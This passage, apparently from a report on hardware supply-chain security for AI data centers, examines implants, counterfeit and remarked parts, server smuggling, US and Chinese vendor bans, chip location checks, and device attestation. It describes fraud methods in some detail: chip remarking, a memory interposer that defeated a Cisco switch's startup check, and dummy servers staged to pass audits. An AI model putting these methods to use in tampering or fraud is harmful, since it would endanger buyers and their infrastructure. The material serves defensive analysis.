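Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, replied to him in the comments that an attacker would not need the factory to put chips on every board, as the skeptics assumed. Companies such as Apple buy in bulk, he wrote, so the factory can often tell who an order is for. The boards will also be connected to one another in a data center, so an attacker needs to alter only a few, plus extras in case some fail or are kept as spares. The implant could stay inactive for a week or a month, until the acceptance tests were over, and then infect one or two neighboring machines. If the owner later found the infection, it would look like an ordinary intrusion from outside.

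Arithmetic supports Robinson's point about the risk of detection. Suppose an attacker alters 4 boards in an order of 10,000 and the buyer X-rays 100 at random. Even if X-rays never miss an implant, the buyer has only about a 4% chance of finding one. If the attacker had altered every board, the first X-ray would reveal the tampering. But Robinson's scheme still relies on malicious software that can spread between servers, and an attacker who has that could often get a first foothold with a stolen password, so an implant is still not the obvious choice.

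A more common argument for added hardware is that it lasts, but it outlasts altered firmware only if the owner rewrites the firmware from a clean copy. A chip survives both a firmware update and a reinstallation of the operating system, and altered firmware can also survive the reinstallation. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated an attack called Cloudborne, in which malicious BMC firmware stayed on a rented cloud server and passed to the next customer. A careful owner would rewrite the firmware, and an implant might then put the malicious version back.

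Added hardware is harder to replace with other methods when the target has no internet connection, because an implant can bring its own. A recent case may show criminals doing this with a Trezor wallet, a small device that keeps the keys to a person's cryptocurrency offline. In October 2026, a customer in Indonesia reported that a wallet bought from a reseller contained an extra circuit board, which sent out the wallet's recovery phrase over a mobile network. Trezor had not yet examined the device when The Hacker News covered the report, so the details may change. A recovery phrase is a short list of words, far less data than a model's weights. The case also fits the skeptics' warning about exposure, because after one report Trezor told everyone who had bought from that reseller since March to move their funds.

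Better software defenses could also push attackers toward hardware. Some processors now encrypt the data in their memory to protect it even from someone who controls the rest of the server. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how researchers got around this protection with an interposer on the memory connection. They also needed control of the server, so the interposer supplemented a software attack. The most realistic role for added hardware in an AI data center may be to get past one defense that software alone can't defeat.

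### Which attackers and targets the argument covers

The skeptics' argument is strongest for criminals, competitors and most spies who target ordinary companies. These attackers would have to build an implant from scratch, and their targets usually have easier ways in, such as internet connections, employees with broad access and unpatched management controllers. The argument also applies to a state that would have to alter a whole production run to reach many companies at once.

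This view is less reliable for an intelligence agency that already has technicians, workshops and a way to divert shipments. The agency has already paid most of the fixed costs, so altering one more server may cost little. It might also alter a diverted server's firmware instead of adding hardware, so the skeptics could be right about implants and the buyer would still receive a compromised machine.

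The most important exception for AI is a cluster whose owner has isolated it from the internet, limited what staff can do and verified its firmware, because an attacker may then have few ways in other than hardware. Most owners have not closed off the easier routes that thoroughly, and they would probably gain more from a firmware patch or a separate management network than from a search for added chips.

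## The view that fraud is the more common danger: counterfeit, remarked and gray-market parts

Judging by the cases that buyers and police have uncovered, most people who alter hardware do it for money. Anyone with access to scrap and a label printer can pass off a used chip as new, and there are many buyers, so on this view an AI company is far more likely to receive a fake than an implant. Few state operations against equipment on its way to a buyer are known, whereas one US Senate inquiry counted about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits in two years.

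The public record probably misses a larger share of implants than of fakes, because fakes often fail and get noticed, whereas spies design implants to keep working undetected. But an enormous number of implants would have to be missing from the record to close a gap this large.

### How the frauds work

To clone a circuit board, a counterfeiter buys a genuine one, copies the layout and has a factory build it with cheaper parts. The clone also needs software, and it is easiest to copy the original maker's. Some makers therefore build in a check that their software is running on their hardware, which a counterfeiter has to defeat.

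Most remarked chips come from discarded circuit boards. Workers heat the boards until the solder melts, pull off the chips, and clean and straighten the pins. They sand the old markings off the top, hide the scratches under a thin black coating, and print a new part number and date. This can make an old chip look new or a slow one look like a faster grade. The chip may well work at first, but the heat and rough handling often shorten its life.

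A third fraud is to pass off a cheaper model of network equipment as a more expensive one. Manufacturers often sell several models with similar hardware and charge more for the ones with extra features. A fraudster can buy the cheaper model, turn on the extra features with pirated software or a false license, and change the label.

Selling stolen or salvaged parts as new takes the least work. A seller cleans a GPU from a retired server, puts it in a new box and calls it new. A stolen GPU may be new, and because it is genuine, no authenticity test will expose it. The buyer would have to check its serial number against a list of stolen goods, which works only if the owner reported the theft.

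### The Senate inquiry

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012) is the best-known attempt to count fakes. It found 1,800 cases of suspect parts, involving more than a million parts in total, in purchases by the US military and its contractors in 2009 and 2010. The committee traced about 100 of the cases to their origin, and some 70% of the parts in those cases to China, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). Suspect parts had reached several aircraft, including the Navy's P-8A Poseidon patrol plane.

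ABC News' *Senate Homes in on China's Role in Counterfeit Parts* (2011) quotes Senator John McCain asking, if a million fakes were caught, "how many were not?" The committee faulted both the Defense Department and its contractors for failing to detect, test or report counterfeit parts, so the true number was probably higher. However, laboratories had not confirmed that every suspected part was counterfeit.

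For *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, tested vendors more directly by setting up a fictitious company and buying 16 military-grade parts on internet trading platforms. None were legitimate, and four vendors supplied parts for part numbers that GAO had made up. GAO deliberately asked for parts that were rare, out of production or nonexistent, so the result shows how willing these vendors were to cheat but is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

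Military buyers are exposed to fraud because weapons stay in service for decades after manufacturers stop making the chips inside them, so repairers have to buy from brokers. AI servers are far too new to have this problem, but during a shortage, a company that can't get GPUs or memory from the maker for months may also try a broker who has some in stock.

Congress tightened the rules for defense purchases at the end of 2011 and has amended them every year since, according to ERAI, an industry body that collects reports of suspect parts. The rules bind defense contractors. A private AI company can take the same precautions but usually has no legal duty to.

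### Fake Cisco equipment

Onur Aksoy, a businessman in Miami, sold fake Cisco equipment from 2013 to 2022. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Onur Aksoy* estimates the retail value of the devices at more than $1 billion, which is roughly what genuine ones would have cost, not what he earned. He used at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least 10 eBay storefronts, and imported tens of thousands of devices from suppliers in China and Hong Kong.

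The suppliers mostly used real but older and cheaper Cisco models, some of which earlier owners had thrown away. They modified these to pass as newer, more expensive ones, according to ITPro's *CEO faces $15 million bill and prison time*, and added convincing labels, boxes and documentation. The buyers included the US Army and Air Force, hospitals and schools. Some devices ended up in classified information systems, according to CRN's *Cisco Fraudster Must Pay $100M, Serve Jail Time*, and others in systems that the GSA Office of Inspector General describes as support platforms for fighter jets.

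Aksoy pleaded guilty in 2023 and later received a 78-month prison sentence. His plea agreement requires him to pay $100 million to Cisco and other victims. Prosecutors treated the case as fraud and did not allege that the devices spied on anyone. But the fakes reached operators of classified networks, whose security rules are among the strictest of any buyer, presumably through resellers who had found a good price.

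A fake can be much more sophisticated than a relabeled old switch. In the fall of 2019, an IT company noticed that some of its Cisco Catalyst 2960-X switches had stopped working after a software upgrade. The company called in the Finnish security firm F-Secure, whose hardware team took two of the switches apart. *The Fake Cisco* (Janushkevich, 2020) describes what the team found.

A genuine switch verifies its startup software before running it, partly to stop people from running Cisco's software on other companies' boards. The first fake had a small extra circuit on the connection to the memory chip that held this software. The circuit exploited a flaw in the verification step, so the switch approved the genuine software and then ran a slightly altered version. In the second fake, the counterfeiters built the same trick into the board's design and replaced the ordinary memory chip with a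 chip of unknown make. That design would have taken considerable money and engineering skill.

The extra circuit was an interposer, and also a hardware implant because it secretly served the counterfeiter. It defeated the kind of startup check that MITRE recommends against hardware tampering, but its only apparent purpose was to make a cloned switch work. F-Secure searched the two devices for a back door and concluded "with a reasonable level of confidence" that there was none, according to the research group's own summary, WithSecure's *The Fake Cisco*.

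The absence of a back door matters because an investigator who finds an unexplained chip on a board will naturally suspect espionage. This one was also well hidden and designed to bypass a security check, yet the motive was apparently profit. Anyone who attributes an added component to a spy therefore needs to show what it does, not just that it is there. The finding also weakens the claim that only a state can build hardware implants, at least for products that sell in large numbers for years.

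Specialists had to do a lot of work to reach even this hedged conclusion about two switches. Most companies would return the fakes for a refund and never learn whether they contained a back door.

### GPUs, memory and stolen cargo

The same frauds affect server parts. ServeTheHome's *Fake Cisco Switches in the Supply Chain Uncovered*, which covers F-Secure's report, also mentions counterfeit Intel Xeon processors sold on Amazon and a suspected fake Intel network adapter. Optical transceivers are another likely target, because a large cluster uses thousands of them and many companies make compatible versions. Cisco's *Identify Counterfeit and Pirated Products* tells customers to look for a holographic label on most of its transceivers and high-speed cables.

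In early 2025, the German technology publisher Heise reported that dealers were selling used Seagate data center hard drives as new. Someone had reset the usual counters of operating hours, and buyers could detect the fraud only because the sellers had overlooked a second log inside the drives, which in some cases still recorded years of use. A fraudster can similarly misrepresent a memory module by rewriting the small chip that stores its size and speed, which the server reads at startup.

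The public cases of fake GPUs mostly involve gaming cards. In April 2025, the American retailer Micro Center found backpacks in about 30 boxes that should have contained NVIDIA's RTX 5090. Workshops in China have removed the GPUs and memory from RTX 4090 cards to build cards for AI servers, and some of the stripped cards have been resold as complete. Buyers discover fakes like these as soon as they try to use them. A worn but working GPU sold as new is harder to spot and would probably do more harm to a data center, where one failure can interrupt a training run that uses thousands of GPUs.

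The shortage of AI hardware also encourages cargo theft, like the hijackings that Tom's Hardware reported. In a common form, thieves use a real trucking company's account to accept a delivery job in its name and drive off with the goods. Buyers who face a long wait may ask fewer questions about a GPU that is available now, and so may buy a stolen one that strangers have had for days or weeks.

### Dummy servers and false labels

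Recent smuggling cases involve genuine AI servers, but they are good evidence that a label or serial number proves little. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Supermicro: co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Taiwan sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they had a company in Southeast Asia buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company then repackaged servers in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China without the required US licenses.

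Supermicro's compliance staff wanted to see the servers in the company's warehouses. The department alleges that the defendants put thousands of dummies (non-working replicas) there and used some of them for an audit in August 2025. Sun and a broker allegedly prepared some of the same dummies again before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce. They used a hair dryer to remove labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this.

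The department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection and does not say whether it succeeded. The audits may not have been a fair test of labels either. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports an allegation that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, who could have overlooked much stronger evidence than a misplaced label. An honest auditor could have identified the dummies by asking someone to switch a few of them on.

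Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, Chang has not appeared in court, and Supermicro is not a defendant. The charges concern export violations, smuggling and deceiving the government. In its account, the Justice Department does not allege that anyone altered the components of the genuine servers.

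In a separate case, smugglers relabeled the real hardware. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), an affidavit by a Commerce Department agent, describes an undercover visit to a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025. Two men were covering NVIDIA's labels on GPU boards with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. The next day, agents found new tape over the anti-tampering tape on the boxes. New labels described the contents as an "Adapter Group" and gave new serial numbers.

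The agents detained about $30.3 million in equipment, including 91 boards with eight H200 GPUs each. They could not identify the part or model of another 23 boards because of the changed labels. The people waiting for the shipment took inspection more seriously than many lawful buyers do. They believed an undercover agent had stolen the goods, and they sent six inspectors to open every box and check the contents against a list and photographs before paying $1 million to get the goods back.

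In this gray-market case, the GPUs were genuine, but several groups of strangers would have opened the boxes before they reached a customer. The inspectors' checks could confirm that the right boards were there but would probably not have revealed an implant. The allegations come from a criminal complaint, and the US Department of Justice (2025) noted that the defendants are presumed innocent.

Prosecutors continue to bring such cases. In October 2026 they charged the owner of a California company with smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Checks on buyers do sometimes work. In another case, involving a planned route through Thailand, NVIDIA told CRN that the would-be smugglers had failed its customer review and received no GPUs from it (*US Indicts Three In Second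 Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). Such checks would not help a customer who needs to know whether a particular server is what the seller claims.

### How laboratories screen suspect parts

A buyer who suspects a batch of chips can send samples to a test laboratory. The laboratory normally starts with cheap checks that leave the part intact and moves on to slower or destructive ones if the risk justifies them.

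| Check | What the laboratory does | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual | Examines the part under a microscope and wipes the surface with solvents | Sanding marks, a fresh coating, wrong lettering, impossible dates | Careful copies and anything inside the package |
| X-ray | Compares the inside of the package with a known genuine part | Missing silicon, or silicon and wiring of the wrong size or shape | Small changes to the circuit |
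| Electrical | Runs the part at its rated speeds and temperatures | Dead, worn or lower-grade chips | Faults that appear later and functions that nobody tests |
| Opening the package | Removes the cover, often with acid, and reads the marks on the silicon | A different chip under a false label | A malicious change to an otherwise genuine design |

The main standards come from SAE International, an engineering association. AS5553 covers how companies that buy and use electronic parts can avoid counterfeits, and AS6081 does the same for distributors. AS6171 sets out test methods, with more tests for parts whose failure would be more serious. A distributors' association publishes IDEA-STD-1010, a standard for visual inspection.

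Opening the package usually destroys the chip, so a laboratory can only do it to a sample. Sampling is good enough for many frauds because a counterfeiter has to sell many fakes to make money. If 5% of a batch of 10,000 chips are fake and the laboratory tests 100 at random, it has a better than 99% chance of picking at least one fake. Sampling gives a buyer much less protection against a spy who alters only a few units, as in the earlier example of four boards in 10,000.

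These standards also mostly concern individual components. A company that buys a complete rack can't send its chips to a laboratory without taking the rack apart, so it has to rely on the assembler to have screened them. Finding a hardware trojan requires different methods, because a genuine chip with a small malicious change could pass all four checks.

### From fraud to espionage

Fraudsters and spies both rely partly on a purchasing department that accepts an unfamiliar seller and a receiving team that checks only the label. F-Secure's researchers warned that counterfeits like the ones they examined "can be easily modified to introduce backdoors", as TechCentral.ie (2020) reported. The counterfeiters had already done the hardest part, which was getting altered software past the switch's startup check. An intelligence agency could buy that method from them, or copy it and sell its own altered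 switches through the same channels.

An agency that sold altered devices on Amazon or eBay would have trouble choosing its victims, because it wouldn't know which switch would end up in a classified network, and most of the devices would go to schools and small companies. The method makes more sense for an agency that controls a broker and waits for the right customer to call, which is more likely in a shortage. An AI company urgently looking for a few hundred transceivers or spare network cards would tell such a broker who it is and where to send them.

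Precautions against fraud therefore also help against some espionage. A company that buys only from the manufacturer or its authorized distributors, and demands a provenance record for each part, keeps out tampered parts sold through brokers, although an agency could still intercept a genuine shipment. If a fake gets through anyway, the company should find out what it does before throwing it away, and check everything else it bought from the same seller for implants. In Help Net Security's *Investigation highlights the dangers of using counterfeit Cisco switches*, F-Secure's Andrea Barisani advised security departments to investigate any counterfeits they had been tricked into using, because they have to take the hardware apart to know whether it did anything worse than fail.

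## The view that trust should follow the country and company of origin

A careful buyer can verify that a part comes from the company on its label. Supporters of vendor bans also want to know which government that company answers to, and they would exclude suppliers under a hostile government even if nobody has found anything wrong with their products.

### The case for bans

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to cooperate with state intelligence work. An honest Chinese manufacturer could therefore receive an order that it can't refuse or disclose. Huawei, which makes network equipment and chips, has said it would refuse any order to install a back door, but supporters of bans reply that no customer can verify that promise.

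A spy agency would gain more from a manufacturer's cooperation than from diverting a shipment, because the manufacturer already has the drawings, the factory and the cryptographic keys that make a firmware update look genuine. The pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 showed how much a state can do when it acts as the supplier.

Supporters also doubt that inspection can clear a suspect product, and Britain's experience strengthens their case. In 2010 Huawei opened a center in England where security-cleared staff examined its products for the British authorities. The center's oversight board reported in 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, because the staff had found serious engineering flaws and could not confirm that the source code they had read was the code running in British networks. The center had not caught Huawei spying, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did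 not believe that the Chinese state had caused the flaws.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes a similar argument about hardware in its 2026 order *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain*. A malicious change in a chip may last as long as the device, and antivirus software and firewalls generally aren't designed to detect it. The buyer of a finished device can't audit its parts, so the FCC wants the device maker to pay for vetting them. The order cites Hudson Institute scholars David Feith and Michael Sobolik, who consider the risk especially high in data centers.

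Even a perfect inspection on delivery day would not guarantee that equipment stays safe, because a supplier can turn hostile later. The FCC warns that chips can accept new firmware and respond to remote signals that activate dormant code. A customer who refuses all updates avoids some of this risk but leaves known security flaws unpatched.

### What the American rules forbid

Four sets of US rules apply this reasoning, and they bind different people.

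| Rule | Whom it binds | What it restricts | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 of the 2019 defense act | Federal agencies and their contractors | Telecom and video surveillance equipment from five Chinese companies | In force |
| Section 5949 of the 2023 defense act | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Electronics containing chips from three Chinese companies | Ban starts December 23, 2027 |
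| FCC Covered List | Anyone who imports or sells listed equipment | New approvals for that equipment | In force and growing |
| Commerce Department supply-chain powers | Companies and buyers under US jurisdiction | Technology deals linked to foreign adversaries | In force, used selectively |

Section 889 names Huawei, ZTE, Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera. Part A stops agencies from buying the covered equipment. Part B stops them from contracting with a company that uses it as a substantial or essential part of any system, even for work unrelated to the government. Equipment that can't route user traffic or read its contents is exempt. The largest American cloud companies have federal contracts, so Part B gives them a strong reason to keep Huawei switches out of their data centers, including those that serve only private customers.

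Section 5949 bans purchases at the level of individual chips. Crowell & Moring's *Section 5949 Proposed Rule Puts the FAR Council's Chips on the Table* identifies the covered companies as the foundry SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. AI servers need a lot of memory, so this is the purchasing ban most likely to affect their components.

The FAR Council, a group of agencies that writes federal purchasing rules, published its draft, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services*, in February 2026. The council argues that risks in a chip become much harder to find and fix once the chip is in a product. Under the draft, a supplier must make a "reasonable inquiry" into where its chips come from and certify the result. If it later discovers a banned chip, it must report it within 72 hours. For critical systems, such as those used for national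 security, the ban also covers products that work with another device containing a banned chip.

The draft has several exceptions. Agencies may keep equipment they already own and buy spare parts for it. Commercial products with no alternative source have until December 23, 2028, and agency heads can grant renewable waivers of up to two years. The FAR Council estimates that the rule will cost $1.86 billion over ten years, almost all of it borne by businesses.

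This purchasing ban doesn't apply to a private AI company that buys servers for its own use. When the ban passed, contractors didn't know whether it would also restrict their own use of the chips, as Part B of section 889 does, according to National Law Review's *Decoupling Chinese Chips*. The draft covers only what they supply to the government, but that includes IT services, so a cloud company renting GPUs to an agency might have to vouch for the chips in those servers.

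The Covered List affects private buyers too, because most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone can import or sell them in the United States, and equipment on the list can't get new authorization. The FCC keeps the list but can add equipment only after Congress or a national security body determines that the equipment poses an unacceptable risk. Older approvals normally remain valid, but *US widens China tech ban to include legacy Huawei, ZTE equipment* (Li, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the ban had been extended to older equipment from those two companies.

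Since October 13, 2026, the FCC has also refused new approvals for any device that contains a "logic-bearing" part from a listed company if it would have refused the same device made entirely by that company. The definition covers digital parts that run at more than 9,000 cycles per second, which includes nearly every modern processor. The FCC's examples include optical transceivers and BMCs. The definition excludes simple resistors, connectors and metal cases, and the FCC has left out firmware for now.

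The FCC first applied the new rule to a wireless video transmitter and a dashboard camera, both with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon (Smalley, 2026, *FCC bans two devices with surveillance chips linked to Huawei*). The ban would probably also cover a data center switch with a HiSilicon chip. It is less clear whether it would cover an AI server, because Huawei's entry covers telecom and video surveillance equipment. The FCC also declined to ban parts from every company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction, so an optical transceiver is not barred merely because it is Chinese.

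Under another proposal, the FCC may prohibit US carriers from connecting to data centers and other facilities run by Covered List companies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (2026). TelecomTV's *FCC votes for further crackdown on Chinese telcos and tech* noted that China Telecom's US division still lists eight network sites in the country. The proposed restriction depends on who operates a facility, so it would not affect a tampered server in an American company's data center.

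The Commerce Department's powers are potentially the broadest. Under a 2019 executive order, it can block or set conditions on technology deals if the supplier is subject to a foreign adversary's control or jurisdiction and the risk is unacceptable. It used these powers against Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 and against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars in 2025. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the administration had shelved planned restrictions on Chinese equipment for US data centers before a meeting between the two countries' presidents. The lawyer Peter Jeydel argues in *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* that the FCC's recent rules raise serious questions about the purpose and future of the Commerce office that holds these powers.

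The department does restrict AI servers through export controls. Since November 19, 2026, it has required licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement limits who can use American hardware but does not keep tampered hardware out of the United States.

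### China's case against American chips

Chinese officials apply the same argument to American products. In May 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, announced that products from the US memory maker Micron had "relatively serious" security problems. It told operators of critical information infrastructure to stop buying them but never published the technical findings. Many observers took the decision as retaliation for US limits on chip sales to China. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Micron planned to stop supplying server chips to data centers in China because its business there had not recovered.

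In July 2025, the regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU it had designed to comply with US export limits. The US government had agreed to allow H20 sales again only weeks earlier. The regulator asked NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors and provide documents. It cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claimed that unnamed American AI experts had described NVIDIA's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature.

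NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in a blog post that the company's GPUs had no back doors or kill switches and should not have them. He argued that hackers could exploit any such function, which would endanger American users too. China has published no evidence that the H20 contains a back door. But a regulator who reasons as the FCC does wouldn't need such evidence, because NVIDIA is subject to US law, controls its chips' firmware and sells a product that customers can't fully inspect.

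China has since gone beyond individual products. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The guidance protects state-funded data centers from a hypothetical American back door and guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers.

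### Location checks on exported chips

Lawmakers did make the calls that the Chinese regulator cited. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify that exported AI chips have not been illegally diverted. The best-known option uses signal timing. A server at a known location sends a message to the GPU, which signs a reply with a key stored in the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message must come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. Delaying the reply can make the chip seem farther away, but making it seem closer would require copying the key or moving the server.

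This kind of check can work without reading the customer's data or being able to shut down the chip. A Chinese customer would still have to trust that NVIDIA's code does nothing else and that a later update won't add a shutdown command. US agents reportedly hid trackers in server shipments, which makes it harder to ask Chinese customers for that trust.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a more flexible version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, says the Commerce Department could choose among several mechanisms, including signal checks and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman objects that periodic audits need not be random, so a smuggler could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case show what such preparation might look like. If the department chose audits, though, it would not need to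 add anything to the chip, and China would have less reason to distrust it.

In mid-November 2026, Congress was still considering the bill and two other chip security bills for the annual defense act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The claim is plausible because Reuters had reported in December 2025 that NVIDIA had built location software that customers could choose to install.

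### Britain and the European Union

Britain banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered them to remove existing Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Under the European Union's 2020 guidelines on 5G security, each member state decided how to treat high-risk suppliers, and their decisions varied. German operators agreed with the government to remove Huawei and ZTE parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would make such restrictions binding across the union and could extend them beyond telecoms to other critical sectors.

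### The charge of protectionism

Critics say that some of these rules protect domestic manufacturers more than they protect users. The best evidence is that since December 2025, officials have added whole categories of foreign-made products to the Covered List: drones, consumer routers, grid-connected power inverters, and advanced robots. A device designed in the United States but assembled in an allied country counts as foreign. Makers can apply for an exemption but must commit to moving production to the United States, according to *Covered List Roundup* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley.

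Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the US Department of War decided that foreign-made inverters eligible for a domestic manufacturing tax credit posed no unacceptable risk. This decision looks particularly bad because eligibility for a tax credit is hardly evidence that an inverter has no back doors.

CCIA's *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC's 2026 Covered List Regime* (2026), a study by a technology trade association that opposes the broad rules, estimates that they cost up to $7.7 billion and that allowing production in friendly countries would save $4.3 billion of that while keeping every ban on a named company. Even if the association has exaggerated the total, it is right that banning named companies and banning production in friendly countries are separate policies. The argument about compulsion under Chinese law supports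 banning Huawei but gives no reason to ban a router made in Taiwan.

Defenders reply that domestic production has a security value of its own. The FAR Council points out that an adversary can also harm a country that depends on it by cutting off supplies, without any tampering. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in September 2026 that the Covered List process was "working exceptionally well", as Neenan (2026) reported in *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions*. The danger of a cutoff is a reasonable argument for having several suppliers but a weak one for excluding allies. The banned categories do not include servers or data center switches. If officials added servers on the same terms, a rack assembled in Taiwan would count as foreign even if an American company had designed it.

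### The charge that nobody has shown tampering

Critics also object that governments punish companies for what they might do. When the FCC announced its first component bans, it cited HiSilicon's marketing, which advertised surveillance chips with built-in face detection. It called the two products potential spyware but did not allege that anyone had found a back door in them.

Some of the attacks officials cite are poor evidence for judging equipment by its origin. The FCC's order mentions a 2022 attack that erased satellite modems in Europe, but those modems served the network of Viasat, an American company, and the attackers got in remotely. The decision to ban foreign routers cites the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon, but according to the US Justice Department, most of the routers those hackers had taken over were old Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates.

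Supporters answer that the law allows bans based on an unacceptable risk, without proof of an attack, and that a government that waits for proof may get it only after the damage is done. Courts have largely accepted this. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank that favors the bans, cites rulings that upheld the exclusion of China Telecom and China Unicom from the US market. But in 2024 a federal appeals court agreed with Hikvision that the FCC had defined "critical infrastructure" too broadly and made the agency reconsider.

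For a state protecting its own networks, acting on risk alone is defensible, because the damage from trusting the wrong supplier could far exceed the price of a different switch. But this approach doesn't help a buyer in a third country. A data center in Brazil or India can get the most advanced GPUs only from companies under US or Chinese authority, and each government has given reasons not to trust the other's suppliers. To choose between those suppliers on grounds other than politics, the buyer needs evidence from the devices themselves.

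## The view that each device should prove what it is

Some specialists want buyers to be able to verify a server without trusting its country of origin or the people who carried it. In this approach, the manufacturer gives each machine a secret key that is very hard to copy. The buyer uses the key to confirm that the machine is the one that left the factory and that it runs firmware the manufacturer approved. The check works the same way in Brazil as in the United States. It can also reveal tampering in transit, which vendor bans do not prevent.

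The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) sets out much of this approach for cloud data centers. Large technology companies share hardware designs through the project, and engineers from IBM, Microsoft, Google and others contributed to the document. They argue that cloud providers can't rely on purchasing contracts alone to ensure products are secure.

The method depends on digital signatures. A device keeps one key private and shares the matching public key. When it signs a message with the private key, anyone with the public key can confirm who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. A certificate is a statement, signed by a company the buyer trusts, that a public key belongs to a particular device.

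### One delivery, step by step

Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) tried this on laptops and servers from several manufacturers, including the Dell PowerEdge R650. NIST published their guide, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, as SP 1800-34.

Dell builds the server to the customer's order and collects data on its parts. The server's BMC creates a pair of keys. A root of trust, which is a secure circuit that holds a device's keys and takes the first measurement that later checks rely on, protects the private key. Dell then signs a platform certificate, which lists the parts and ties the list to the server's key. Dell stores the certificate in the BMC and validates it before shipping.

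When the machine arrives, the buyer runs Dell's verification program, which needs no network connection. The program first checks that Dell signed the certificate and that nobody has altered it. It then challenges the BMC to show that it holds the matching private key. If either check fails, the program stops. Otherwise it compares the signed list with the parts the machine reports and flags any that are missing or different.

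An interceptor could not pass the challenge by copying an untouched server's certificate onto a tampered one, because the private key would still be in the untouched server. The list also includes the serial number of a certificate for the server's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), so someone who moved the BMC to another board would have to move the TPM as well.

Once the buyer accepts the server, the same kind of evidence can cover its firmware. At each start, the root of trust computes a hash of the first piece of firmware before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. Each piece of firmware then hashes the next before starting it. The TPM keeps the results in registers that software can extend but not overwrite while the machine is running:

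$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here *m* is the new measurement, *H* is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the TPM joins the old register value and the new measurement end to end before hashing them. Each register value depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious firmware can't erase the measurement that the previous piece took of it.

To request an attestation, the buyer's software (the verifier) sends the machine a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values. An attacker can't replay an earlier clean answer because it would contain the wrong nonce. The verifier then compares the measurements with reference values, usually from the manufacturer.

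The NIST prototype didn't go this far for most firmware. It relied mainly on Eclypsium's scanner, which stores a first scan of each machine and reports later changes. That first scan has limited use if someone altered the firmware before delivery, although the scanner also flags unexpected firmware versions. Diamond and colleagues left signed reference values for startup firmware to future work.

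### What NIST tested

The NIST team tested Intel's verification software with a parts list from a different machine, and then with an incorrect platform certificate. Validation failed both times, as it should. To test the software used for Dell and HP laptops, the team changed the virtual hardware of a simulated computer, and the monitoring system detected the change. In another test, an HP laptop locked itself after someone removed its cover.

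Three Seagate hard drives had their own keys. Intel's software sent each drive a challenge containing the time, checked the signed reply against Seagate's certificates, and then asked for signed hashes of the drive's firmware. The team got the correct hashes from Seagate, because a signed hash is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know the correct value.

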